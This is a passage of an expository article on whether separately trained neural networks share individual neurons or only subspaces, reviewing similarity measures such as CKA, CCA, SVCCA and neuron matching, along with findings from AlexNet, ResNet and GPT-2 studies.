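# Do separately trained neural networks share neurons, or only the subspaces that neurons span?

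## What can be compared between two trained networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. One popular choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The results form the list that goes to the next layer. A neuron, or unit, is one entry in a layer's output list. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and there "neuron" means a channel, the outputs of one filter at all positions. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) uses the word this way.

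The weights in those sums come from training. A program sets them to random numbers, then feeds the network batches of examples in random order, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Each complete run of this procedure is called a training run, or a seed, after the number that starts the random-number generator.

Two networks trained with the same procedure usually reach about the same accuracy, but they may work differently inside. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes similarity of outputs from similarity of internal activity. If two networks give different outputs, and their final layers alone do not explain the difference, then their internal activity must differ somewhere. But networks with similar outputs can also have quite dissimilar internal activity. This matters to researchers who try to explain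 networks part by part, because an explanation of one neuron is much less useful if the next training run produces no such neuron.

### Activation vectors and spans

Suppose a researcher feeds the same 10,000 images to two networks and records the output of every neuron in one layer of each. This gives a table $X$ for each network, with 10,000 rows and one column per neuron. Each row contains the whole layer's response to one image, and each column contains one neuron's responses to all the images, which is called the neuron's activation vector.

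*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents a neuron as a vector of its activations, with one entry per input, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. This subspace contains every weighted sum of those vectors. Two vectors that aren't multiples of each other span a plane, and infinitely many other pairs span the same plane. Two layers can therefore span the same subspace without sharing any neurons.

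The usual measure of similarity between two individual neurons is the correlation between their activation vectors. It equals 1 when one vector is a stretched or shifted copy of the other and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The correlation depends on the inputs, so neurons that are highly correlated on photographs may not be on random noise.

### Why two runs end with different weights

Part of the difference between two runs is trivial. Take a layer with $d$ neurons, where neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, a constant $b_j$, and outgoing weights $a_j$. What the next layer receives is

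$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

with $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function. The order of the terms in a sum does not matter. Anyone can therefore shuffle the neurons, weights and all, and get a network that computes exactly the same function; *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives this as a one-line proof. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ such orderings, which for 512 neurons is a number with 1,167 digits. Neuron 5 of one run has no reason to correspond to neuron 5 of another.

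In a ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the network's output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering neurons works for any nonlinear function, while rescaling fails for some, such as the sigmoid. Whether a ReLU network has symmetries besides these two depends on its weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, for certain architectures, a sizeable region of possible weight settings has no others.

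The rest of the difference comes from training itself, which is extremely sensitive to small disturbances. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment in which the only change was to one starting weight, by an amount on the order of $5\cdot10^{-10}$. Across many such runs, performance varied roughly as much as it did under any other source of randomness. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) the disturbance was to multiply one random weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the training data, the disturbed and undisturbed networks had an average disagreement of 5.14%, against 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. (In short training runs the disturbance mattered much less.)

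Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that most of this sensitivity occurs in an early "chaotic" phase of training and fades quickly afterwards. They measured how far apart the runs drifted both in the raw weights and after reordering one network's neurons to fit the other's. The second measurement is more relevant here because the order of neurons is arbitrary, so a useful comparison has to ignore it. How much else a comparison should ignore is an open question.

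### Comparisons from strict to lenient

Every similarity measure ignores some changes to a layer. Klabunde and colleagues describe these changes as groups of transformations. If a measure is invariant to a group, it cannot distinguish two layers that differ only by a member of that group. The main measures can be ordered by how much they ignore. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the activation tables of the two networks, with each column shifted to have mean zero, and $x_i$ and $y_j$ are single columns.

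**Reordering.** The strictest comparison in common use is one-to-one matching. It pairs each neuron of one network with a different neuron of the other so that the total correlation is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}(x_i,\,y_{\pi(i)}),$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orderings. Trying them all is hopeless, but Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, note that this is the linear assignment problem, for which a fast exact algorithm exists. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

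Semi-matching pairs each neuron of the first network with the neuron of the second that it correlates with most, even if several neurons share the same partner. The score is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \operatorname{corr}(x_i, y_j)$, which is never lower than the one-to-one score. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) generalised one-to-one matching to layers of unequal width by letting a neuron divide its weight among several partners. The soft-matching score is $\max_P \sum_{ij} P_{ij}\operatorname{corr}(x_i, y_j)$, where $P$ has no negative entries, all its rows have the same sum, and all its columns have the same sum.

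**Rotation.** A rotation is a change of axes that keeps lengths and angles, so that each new coordinate mixes the old ones. (The measures below ignore mirror images too, and reorderings count as a special case.) The Procrustes distance looks for the rotation that brings one layer closest to the other,

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and both tables have first been scaled to size 1. A distance of zero means a perfect fit.

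Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, needs no search. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks as

$$\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator of this fraction sums the squared products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. The sum can be rewritten as a measure of whether images that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. Rotations don't affect it, because they leave all distances between images unchanged.

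**Any invertible linear map.** The most lenient measures also allow stretching and skewing, as long as nobody loses information by it. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s neurons and the weighted sum of $Y$'s neurons that correlate best, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The mean of the squared correlations is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p},$$

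where $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are sets of perpendicular unit vectors with the same spans as $X$ and $Y$, and $p$ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The individual neurons have vanished from the formula, so CCA depends on the two spans and nothing else.

Linear regression predicts each neuron of $X$ from a weighted sum of all the neurons of $Y$. Its score is the share of variance explained, $R^2 = \lVert Q_Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 / \lVert X\rVert_F^2$. The score depends on $Y$ only through the span of its neurons, while $X$ enters with its own neurons and their scales, so predicting $Y$ from $X$ generally gives a different score.

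The argument for ignoring invertible linear maps, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to Raghu and colleagues, is that a linear layer coming next could undo any such map without changing what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues had two objections. First, stretching the activations affects training, because gradient descent learns large directions of variation sooner than small ones, and networks from different random starts tend to share their large directions. Second, they proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, the neurons span the entire space, so any two such layers get the same score. Two wide networks would then look identical on a small test set, however little they had in common.

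### A worked example with two neurons

Let network A have two neurons whose preactivations, meaning the weighted sums before the nonlinear function, are $x_1$ and $x_2$. They are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Network B has

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also uncorrelated with variance 1. Both of B's neurons have a correlation of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ with $x_1$. Their correlations with $x_2$ are $0.71$ for $y_1$ and $-0.71$ for $y_2$, so no neuron of A has a close counterpart in B. The best pairing matches $x_1$ with $y_2$ and $x_2$ with $y_1$, for an average correlation of 0.71. Pairing the neurons in the order given yields an average of zero, so reordering matters even here.

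But A's and B's neurons span the same subspace. The sum of B's two neurons divided by $\sqrt2$ is exactly $x_1$, and their difference divided by $\sqrt2$ is $x_2$. Regression is perfect, and so is the score on any measure that rotation and reflection don't change, because B is A rotated by 45 degrees and reflected.

Shrinking $y_2$ to a tenth of its size loses no information, but the layer is then no longer a rotation of A, only a more general linear transformation of it.

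| Comparison | What it ignores | A against B | A against B with $y_2$ shrunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one matching (mean correlation) | order | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect fit) | order, rotation | 0 | 0.67 |
| Linear CKA | order, rotation | 1 | 0.71 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression, A predicted from B | any invertible linear map of B | 1 | 1 |

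The ordering has one exception, because correlation ignores the scale of each neuron and CKA does not. A copy of A with its second neuron shrunk to a tenth would score 1 on matching but only 0.71 on CKA.

The example's result also depends on using preactivations. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed, and every neuron then goes through a ReLU. A direct calculation shows that regression from B now recovers about 82% of the variance of A's first neuron and 57% of the second's. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it, and the two networks' neurons no longer span the same subspace.

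Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a layer as having a privileged basis when the network treats the directions of individual neurons differently from arbitrary directions in the layer. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words, have no privileged basis, because one can apply any invertible linear map to them and its inverse to the next weights without changing the model's output. In a layer with a privileged basis, training may push meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons, though Elhage and colleagues are clear that nothing guarantees it.

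### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call those meaningful quantities features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog's snout" or "is in French", whether or not one neuron is devoted to it. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. It is also awkward for comparing training runs, because "reliably" comes close to making recurrence across runs part of the definition.

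In the standard picture, features are directions. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ on some input, the layer's activity is $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where the direction $w_i$ lists how strongly each neuron responds to feature $i$. When $w_i$ has a single nonzero entry, only one neuron responds to feature $i$. The full set of directions is the network's arrangement, the way it distributes its features over its neurons. Two training runs could represent the same features in different arrangements.

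A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to connectionist writing of the early 1980s. Superposition is the claim that a layer as a whole represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any extra features must overlap and interfere with others.

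Interference between features can do little harm if the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ recovers the first feature, a ReLU applied to $-h$ recovers the second, and the scheme fails only when both are present. If each is present independently on 5% of inputs, that happens on one input in 400. The best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, training alone produced such solutions. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when features were common, and all five, as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

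Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Network B above already shows why. Read $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two features, and each of B's neurons responds to both, although there are two features for two neurons and their directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to make this point, and they define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged. (Their definition also requires that some decoder can read the features back, and it can apply to a set of features no larger than the layer. The older definition, more features than dimensions, is the one in use here.)

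Mixing can also arise by accident in a layer that has privileged axes and enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron, and that training can then reinforce the overlap. If 256 features are each assigned at random to one of 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs of features will share a neuron on average.

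The two claims therefore need different evidence, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains. One neuron that responds to unrelated inputs is enough to show polysemanticity, but showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than there are neurons. Researchers don't know the features of a real network or their directions, so they have to estimate them. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to represent a layer's activity with a few active entries from a long list, hoping that each entry, or latent, is one feature.

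Two training runs can be compared by their neurons, spans, or features. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer, and comparing neurons means checking whether each has its own counterpart in the other run. The span of a group of neurons is everything that weighted sums of them can produce. Comparing spans shows whether two groups carry the same linear information, regardless of which neurons carry it. A feature is a property of the input that one or more neurons may represent, and comparing features shows whether the two runs represent the same properties, even in different arrangements.

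## The finding: many neurons have no counterpart, while small groups do

Li and colleagues trained four networks modelled on AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three more in which each neuron receives input from the whole layer before it. The original network split some layers into two halves to fit on two graphics cards. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any groupings of neurons they saw would come from training alone.

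The four networks started from different random weights but reached similar accuracy, with a correct first guess on 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation images. Li and colleagues ran the whole validation set through the networks and recorded every neuron's activations. In conv1, each of the 96 neurons has an output at 55 × 55 positions, so its activation vector contains 3,025 numbers per image.

### How many neurons have a match

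Most of the published results compare two of the four networks, Net1 and Net2. In conv1, 17% of Net1's neurons had no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3 and 92% in conv4, then fell to 75% in conv5. The 0.5 threshold is low, since a neuron that correlates at 0.5 with another explains only a quarter of its variance. Li and colleagues don't say whether they counted semi-matches or one-to-one matches, and one-to-one matching would give somewhat higher shares of unmatched neurons.

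Individual neurons vary widely around these averages. The best-matched neurons have correlations close to 1 with their counterparts, while the worst-matched neurons in conv1 reach only about 0.3 with any neuron in the other network. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, and that each also learns some rarer ones that the other may not.

Semi-matching and one-to-one matching mostly choose the same partner for well-matched neurons. Where they choose differently, the one-to-one partner is often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that two networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same subspace. Suppose six neurons in Net1 and five in Net2 respond to faces, and both sets span the same subspace. One-to-one matching can pair five of the Net1 neurons with face neurons in Net2, but it must pair the sixth with one of the remaining neurons, which may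 have nothing to do with faces. Semi-matching can pair the sixth with a face neuron that already has a partner, so the sixth neuron's score stays high.

This explains the gap between the two scores, but not why a neuron would also lack a good partner under semi-matching. One later explanation is superposition, which *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) examines.

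Correlation only detects linear relations, so Li and colleagues also matched neurons by mutual information. This measures how much knowing one neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the other's, whether or not their relation is linear. The results were similar overall, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

### Predicting a neuron from a few others

A neuron without a counterpart might still be a weighted sum of several neurons in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained what they called a mapping layer, which predicts every neuron of one network from the neurons of the other at the same position in the image. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two activation tables, it looks for weights $W$ that minimise

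$$\lVert Y - XW\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|.$$

The second term penalizes the size of the weights. It drives many weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer neurons in each prediction. With $\lambda = 0$ the mapping layer is ordinary linear regression, and with a strong penalty it approaches a one-to-one mapping. Statisticians call this method the LASSO.

In conv1 and conv2, the prediction error hardly changed until the penalty rose above $10^{-3}$, even though most weights were zero by then. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a slightly stronger penalty, which left an average of 4.7 source neurons per predicted neuron and gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 with no penalty. For conv2, they chose a penalty of $10^{-3}$, which left an average of 2.5 source neurons and gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 with no penalty.

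Next they looked for groups of neurons that predict each other. They put the weights into a larger table with a row and a column for every neuron of both networks, and applied a standard clustering procedure:

1. Find the two neurons with the largest weight between them and merge them into a cluster.
2. Treat the cluster as a single item, whose weight to any other item is the average over its members.
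3. Repeat until everything is in one cluster.

In conv1, most of the first merges joined one neuron from Net1 with one from Net2. The next levels up contained small groups of neurons from both networks. Li and colleagues illustrated two of these groups, each with four neurons from Net1 and four from Net2, and described them as four-dimensional subspaces that the two networks share.

A second clustering method, which used the correlations instead of the prediction weights, produced clusters with unequal numbers of neurons from the two networks. In conv2, four neurons of Net1 and three of Net2 all responded to green objects, a mismatch like the one in the example with faces. Some clusters contained neurons from only one network.

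Li and colleagues related these results to an old debate about whether neural networks use local or distributed codes. In a local code, a single neuron represents each thing. In a fully distributed code, single neurons have no special role, and only the subspace they span matters. One-to-one matches for every neuron would suggest a local code, and a fully distributed code would be more likely if predicting a neuron took a dense combination of the whole other layer. The results fell in between, and they concluded that the first two layers use a mix of a local code and a "slightly distributed" one, in which a few neurons together represent each thing.

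### How far the data support shared subspaces

Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that several networks share the low-dimensional subspaces that neurons span, but not the individual neurons. They don't limit this conclusion to particular layers, but their evidence comes from conv1 and conv2. In conv3 to conv5, the mapping layer predicted poorly even with no penalty, for reasons they said they did not fully understand, and they omitted the sparse results for those layers.

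To judge how poor these predictions were, we need to know what score a useless prediction would get. The paper doesn't give this score, but we can work it out. Li and colleagues scaled the activations so that a layer's response to one image has an average squared length of about 1. Predicting zero everywhere would therefore give an average squared error of about 1 per image. They trained their networks with Caffe, a software package whose *Sum-of-Squares / Euclidean Loss Layer* divides the squared error by two. If they used this loss for the mapping layer too, predicting zero everywhere would score about 0.5.

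The errors under the heaviest penalty fit this well. They lie between 0.477 and 0.517 in all five layers, as expected if the penalty drove nearly all the weights to zero. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues do not name their loss function. If it is right, an error of $L$ means that the mapping explains a fraction $1 - 2L$ of the variance. The last column of this table lists that fraction.

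| Layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 | Error, no penalty | Lowest error at any penalty | Error, heaviest penalty | Variance explained at the lowest error (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 | 68% |
| conv2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 | 33% |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 | 23% |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 | 15% |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 | 13% |

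On this reading, the case for small shared groups is reasonably good in conv1, where 4.7 neurons explain about 53% of the variance of a neuron in the other network. It is much weaker in conv2, where 2.5 neurons explain about 22%. Single neurons do nearly as well there. Since 63% of conv2's neurons have a match above 0.5, and such a match explains more than a quarter of the variance, the best single partners must explain at least 16% on average. The small groups therefore add six percentage points at most. (The penalty also shrinks the weights that it doesn't remove, so the same few neurons might do better if someone refitted their weights without it.)

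The mapping layers probably hadn't finished training, either. In every layer the error was lower with a penalty of $10^{-4}$ than with none, but a fully trained mapping with no penalty should fit its training data at least as well as a penalised one. In conv5, a quarter of the neurons have a match above 0.5, so predicting each of them from its best match alone, and the rest not at all, would give an error below 0.47. The mapping with no penalty had an error of 0.484. Li and colleagues suggested two possible causes, poor optimisation and deeper layers that really are unique to each network, and their data are consistent with both.

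Geometry also gives a reason to doubt that small shared subspaces explain the unmatched neurons in the deeper layers. Suppose four neurons of one network span exactly the same subspace as four neurons of the other, and the neurons within each network are uncorrelated. The squared correlations between any one of these neurons and the four in the other network then add up to 1, so at least one must be 0.25 or more, which means a correlation of at least 0.5 in size. A neuron's best match can therefore be below 0.5 only if its strongest correlation is negative. In conv4, 92% of the neurons had no match above 0.5. If the two networks do share subspaces there, most of those subspaces must have more than four dimensions, or the neurons within each network must be correlated with each other.

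The clustering in conv1 is inconclusive because it shows which neurons help predict which others, but not how closely two groups' spans coincide. Li and colleagues did not measure that or run the clustering on a random baseline.

### The same question with newer networks

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared pairs of networks under three kinds of map: reordering the neurons, rotating the layer (Procrustes), and any linear map. They used ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19, which are convolutional networks with more layers than AlexNet. For each design, they trained two networks from different seeds on ImageNet and two more on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 categories.

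They scored all three maps the same way. They fitted each map on four fifths of the images, used it to predict the other network's activations on the remaining fifth, and correlated the predictions with the actual activations. They repeated this until each fifth had served once as the test. Because the test images were not used for fitting, fitting noise doesn't raise a flexible map's score. To save computation, they used only the central position of each convolutional neuron's output, and a randomly chosen position gave nearly the same results.

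Linear maps scored highest, followed by rotations (Procrustes) and then reordering. Linear maps scored only slightly higher than rotations, so a rotation can align most of what a linear map can. All three scores fell with depth. Kapoor and colleagues describe the alignment in deeper layers as still above 0.5. They presumably mean linear maps and rotations, because the score for reordering drops below 0.3 in every network they tested.

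Like AlexNet's, the deeper layers of these newer networks thus have few close matches between single neurons. A linear map does partly align these layers, which makes it more likely that poor training at least partly caused Li and colleagues' weak results in the deeper layers. But even a correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variance unexplained.

To test whether reordering scores reflect real matches between neurons, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one of the two networks and matched the neurons again. The rotation leaves the span unchanged but replaces each neuron with a random mixture of neurons. If individual neurons had no special status, the score would stay the same. The table gives the lowest and highest scores over the layers of each network. The lowest scores before and after rotation may come from different layers.

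| Network | Trained on | Reordering score | Reordering score after random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR100 | 0.247 to 0.752 | 0.215 to 0.689 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR100 | 0.254 to 0.828 | 0.242 to 0.828 |
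| VGG16 | CIFAR100 | 0.277 to 0.769 | 0.239 to 0.661 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR100 | 0.273 to 0.758 | 0.231 to 0.684 |

Rotation lowered the score in every layer of the ImageNet networks. Kapoor and colleagues report differences of up to 202%, in one layer of ResNet18. These percentages must be relative to the score after rotation, because a score can't fall by more than 100% of itself. The original neurons in that layer therefore matched about three times as well as random mixtures did. On CIFAR100 the effect was smaller, and in one layer of ResNet50 the rotated score was slightly higher.

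Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the networks converge on the same axes as well as the same overall geometry. The drop after rotation is good evidence for this, but the high reordering scores alone are not, because random mixtures of neurons also reach 0.56 to 0.83 in the best layer of each network. This is probably because a few strong patterns dominate the activity of those layers, which makes almost any mixture of neurons correlate with almost any other.

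Kapoor and colleagues found no such drop in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a vector. Separately trained transformers matched equally well before and after rotation. They suggest that the ReLU causes the difference. After a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, and the only rotations that keep every list of nonnegative numbers nonnegative are reorderings. Transformers use a smoother function, the GELU, whose output can be slightly negative.

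This argument assumes that the activations fill the whole nonnegative region. If the joint activity of two neurons always points between 30 and 60 degrees, it could be rotated by 30 degrees in either direction without either activation becoming negative. The comparison with transformers also has a weakness. Kapoor and colleagues analysed the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches. In the standard design, each transformer block adds its output to this vector, and no GELU acts on the vector's own coordinates. If they took the vector between blocks, as is usual, they weren't comparing neurons in the sense used here, and one would expect no shared axes.

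### When the similarity appears

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked the Procrustes score over the first ten passes through the training data. Most of the alignment appeared during the first pass, long before accuracy peaked. Alignment in the earliest layers changed little, and training sometimes reduced it. Even before training, these layers compute something close to a linear function of the image, so a rotation can align two of them fairly well. High similarity in the first layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same things.

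Kapoor and colleagues also compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones, since two networks at the same point in training might look alike only because they pass through the same stages on the way to a solution. Again, most of the alignment appeared within the first pass. They conclude that the images and the network's design drive the convergence more than the task does.

The timing alone doesn't establish this, because one pass already includes every training image with its label. Networks that Kapoor and colleagues trained without labels, using a method called MoCo, provide better evidence, because most of the alignment also appeared during the first pass. In these networks, random rotation lowered the average reordering score by about 15%. The researchers did not track the reordering score over training, so their results do not show when individual neurons begin to match.

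The similarity also depends on the input images. On 17 altered image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise, the early layers of two networks were about as similar to each other as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers were less similar.

### Neurons that recur in language models

In language models, only a very small share of neurons have a close counterpart. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to compare five training runs of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. They say earlier research had mixed results on whether separate training runs learn similar representations, and quote Wang and colleagues (2018) as finding "very low similarity".

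Their test included a baseline much like Kapoor and colleagues' random rotation. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another run, subtracted its highest correlation with random mixtures of that run's neurons, and averaged the difference over the four other runs. They called a neuron universal if this average exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. GPT-2 uses GELUs, so some neurons can line up across runs even without ReLUs.

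A given neuron matched about equally well in every run. For the universal neurons in the medium-sized model, the best correlation in the most similar run was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar run. This fits Li and colleagues' idea of a shared core, although in GPT-2 the core is a tiny part of the network.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that 4.74% of neurons in the small GPT-2 were universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.71% at three quarters, slightly more than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%. Nandan and colleagues judged each pair of runs separately instead of averaging over four, which may account for part of the difference. The share also depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. At three quarters of training, Nandan and colleagues counted 11.33%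 of neurons as universal with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

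## The case for comparing subspaces

Only a few per cent of GPT-2's neurons recur from one training run to the next, yet runs of the same network usually perform about equally well. One explanation is that the neurons in different runs span the same subspaces. Two runs could then divide the same information among different neurons without affecting what the rest of the network can do with it.

### What the next layer can compute

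The main argument for this view is algebraic. The next layer uses the current layer's outputs only through weighted sums. Let $X$ be one network's activation table, and let $W$ hold the next layer's weights, with one column for each neuron in that next layer. The weighted sums for all inputs are then $XW$.

Now take a second network with table $Y$, and suppose its neurons have the same span. Every column of $X$ is then a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$, so some matrix $M$ satisfies $X = YM$, and

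$$XW = (YM)W = Y(MW).$$

If we attach the first network's next layer to the second network and change that layer's weights from $W$ to $MW$, it computes the same sums as before, so its outputs and everything after them are also the same. This works for any $W$ and in both directions, so a next layer can compute the same things from either set of neurons. The two-neuron networks A and B above are an example.

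The argument covers only the inputs in the tables. It is also about what a next layer could compute with suitable weights, which training might not find. That was part of Kornblith and colleagues' objection to ignoring all invertible linear maps.

Real spans never coincide exactly. If the best linear map leaves an error $E$, so that $X = YM + E$, the next layer's sums are off by $EW$, where $W$ is that layer's weights. The effect depends on how much weight $W$ gives to the directions of the error, so a large error can be harmless and a small one can be ruinous. Whether a regression that explains 95% of the variance is good enough therefore depends on the later layers. Researchers can test the view by measuring how well the spans line up, or by connecting one network's layers to the other's and checking whether the combined network works.

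### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues took the first approach. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, has four steps:

1. Record the activation vectors of a layer in each network on the same inputs.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each table. This replaces the neurons with perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along them. Keep just enough directions to account for 99% of the variance.
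3. Apply CCA to the two reduced sets.
4. Average the correlations of the resulting pairs of directions.

The second step is needed because CCA ignores scale, so it weights a direction of faint noise as heavily as one that dominates the layer. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-dimensional layer and two 200-dimensional layers that contain it. The remaining 150 dimensions are noise in one of the larger layers and useful in the other. CCA alone gives the same result for both, with 50 correlations of 1 and the rest 0.

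In a toy example, two small networks learned to compute four functions of a single number. The most active neurons in the two networks traced visibly different curves, but the best-aligned directions were nearly identical, apart from some reversed signs.

They then tested whether the shared directions matter to the network. They trained two convolutional networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and used SVCCA to rank the directions in each layer. When they kept only the top 25 directions of activity in a 512-neuron layer, accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. They needed far more than 25 neurons to reach the same accuracy, whether they chose neurons at random or took the most active ones.

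These directions are also spread over many neurons. In one layer, keeping only 100 well-chosen neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping only the first 20 directions, so each direction must involve at least five neurons on average.

This is good evidence that a small subspace accounts for most of the layer's effect on the network's answer, and that single neurons are a poor way to describe that subspace. But the number 25 is less surprising than it looks, because a ten-category output layer computes only ten weighted sums, so at most ten directions of the layer just before it can affect the answer.

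When SVCCA was used to compare two networks trained from different seeds, their first and last layers were similar, but their middle layers differed more. Raghu and colleagues noted that this agrees with Li and colleagues' work. The SVCCA results therefore don't show that two runs span the same subspace at every depth, even setting aside the known limits of CCA-based scores.

### Are neurons more meaningful than random directions?

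In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already questioned whether single neurons are special. A common way to interpret a neuron is to look for what the images that activate it most have in common. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations on image $x$, these are the images with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle$, where $e_i$ picks out neuron $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, so they selected images by a random weighted sum of all the layer's activations.

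They tried this on AlexNet and on a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using images that the networks had not seen in training. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single neurons. For example, one MNIST neuron responded to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction responded to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning in the higher layers lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

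But they judged this by eye, and for MNIST they showed only four neurons and four random directions. The test is also easy to pass, because images of the same digit tend to produce similar activity. If one image scores highly along a direction, even a random one, others of the same digit probably will too.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a count. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions showing any of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, they took the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. A neuron counted as a detector of a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the area the two sets of regions covered together. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons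 detected.

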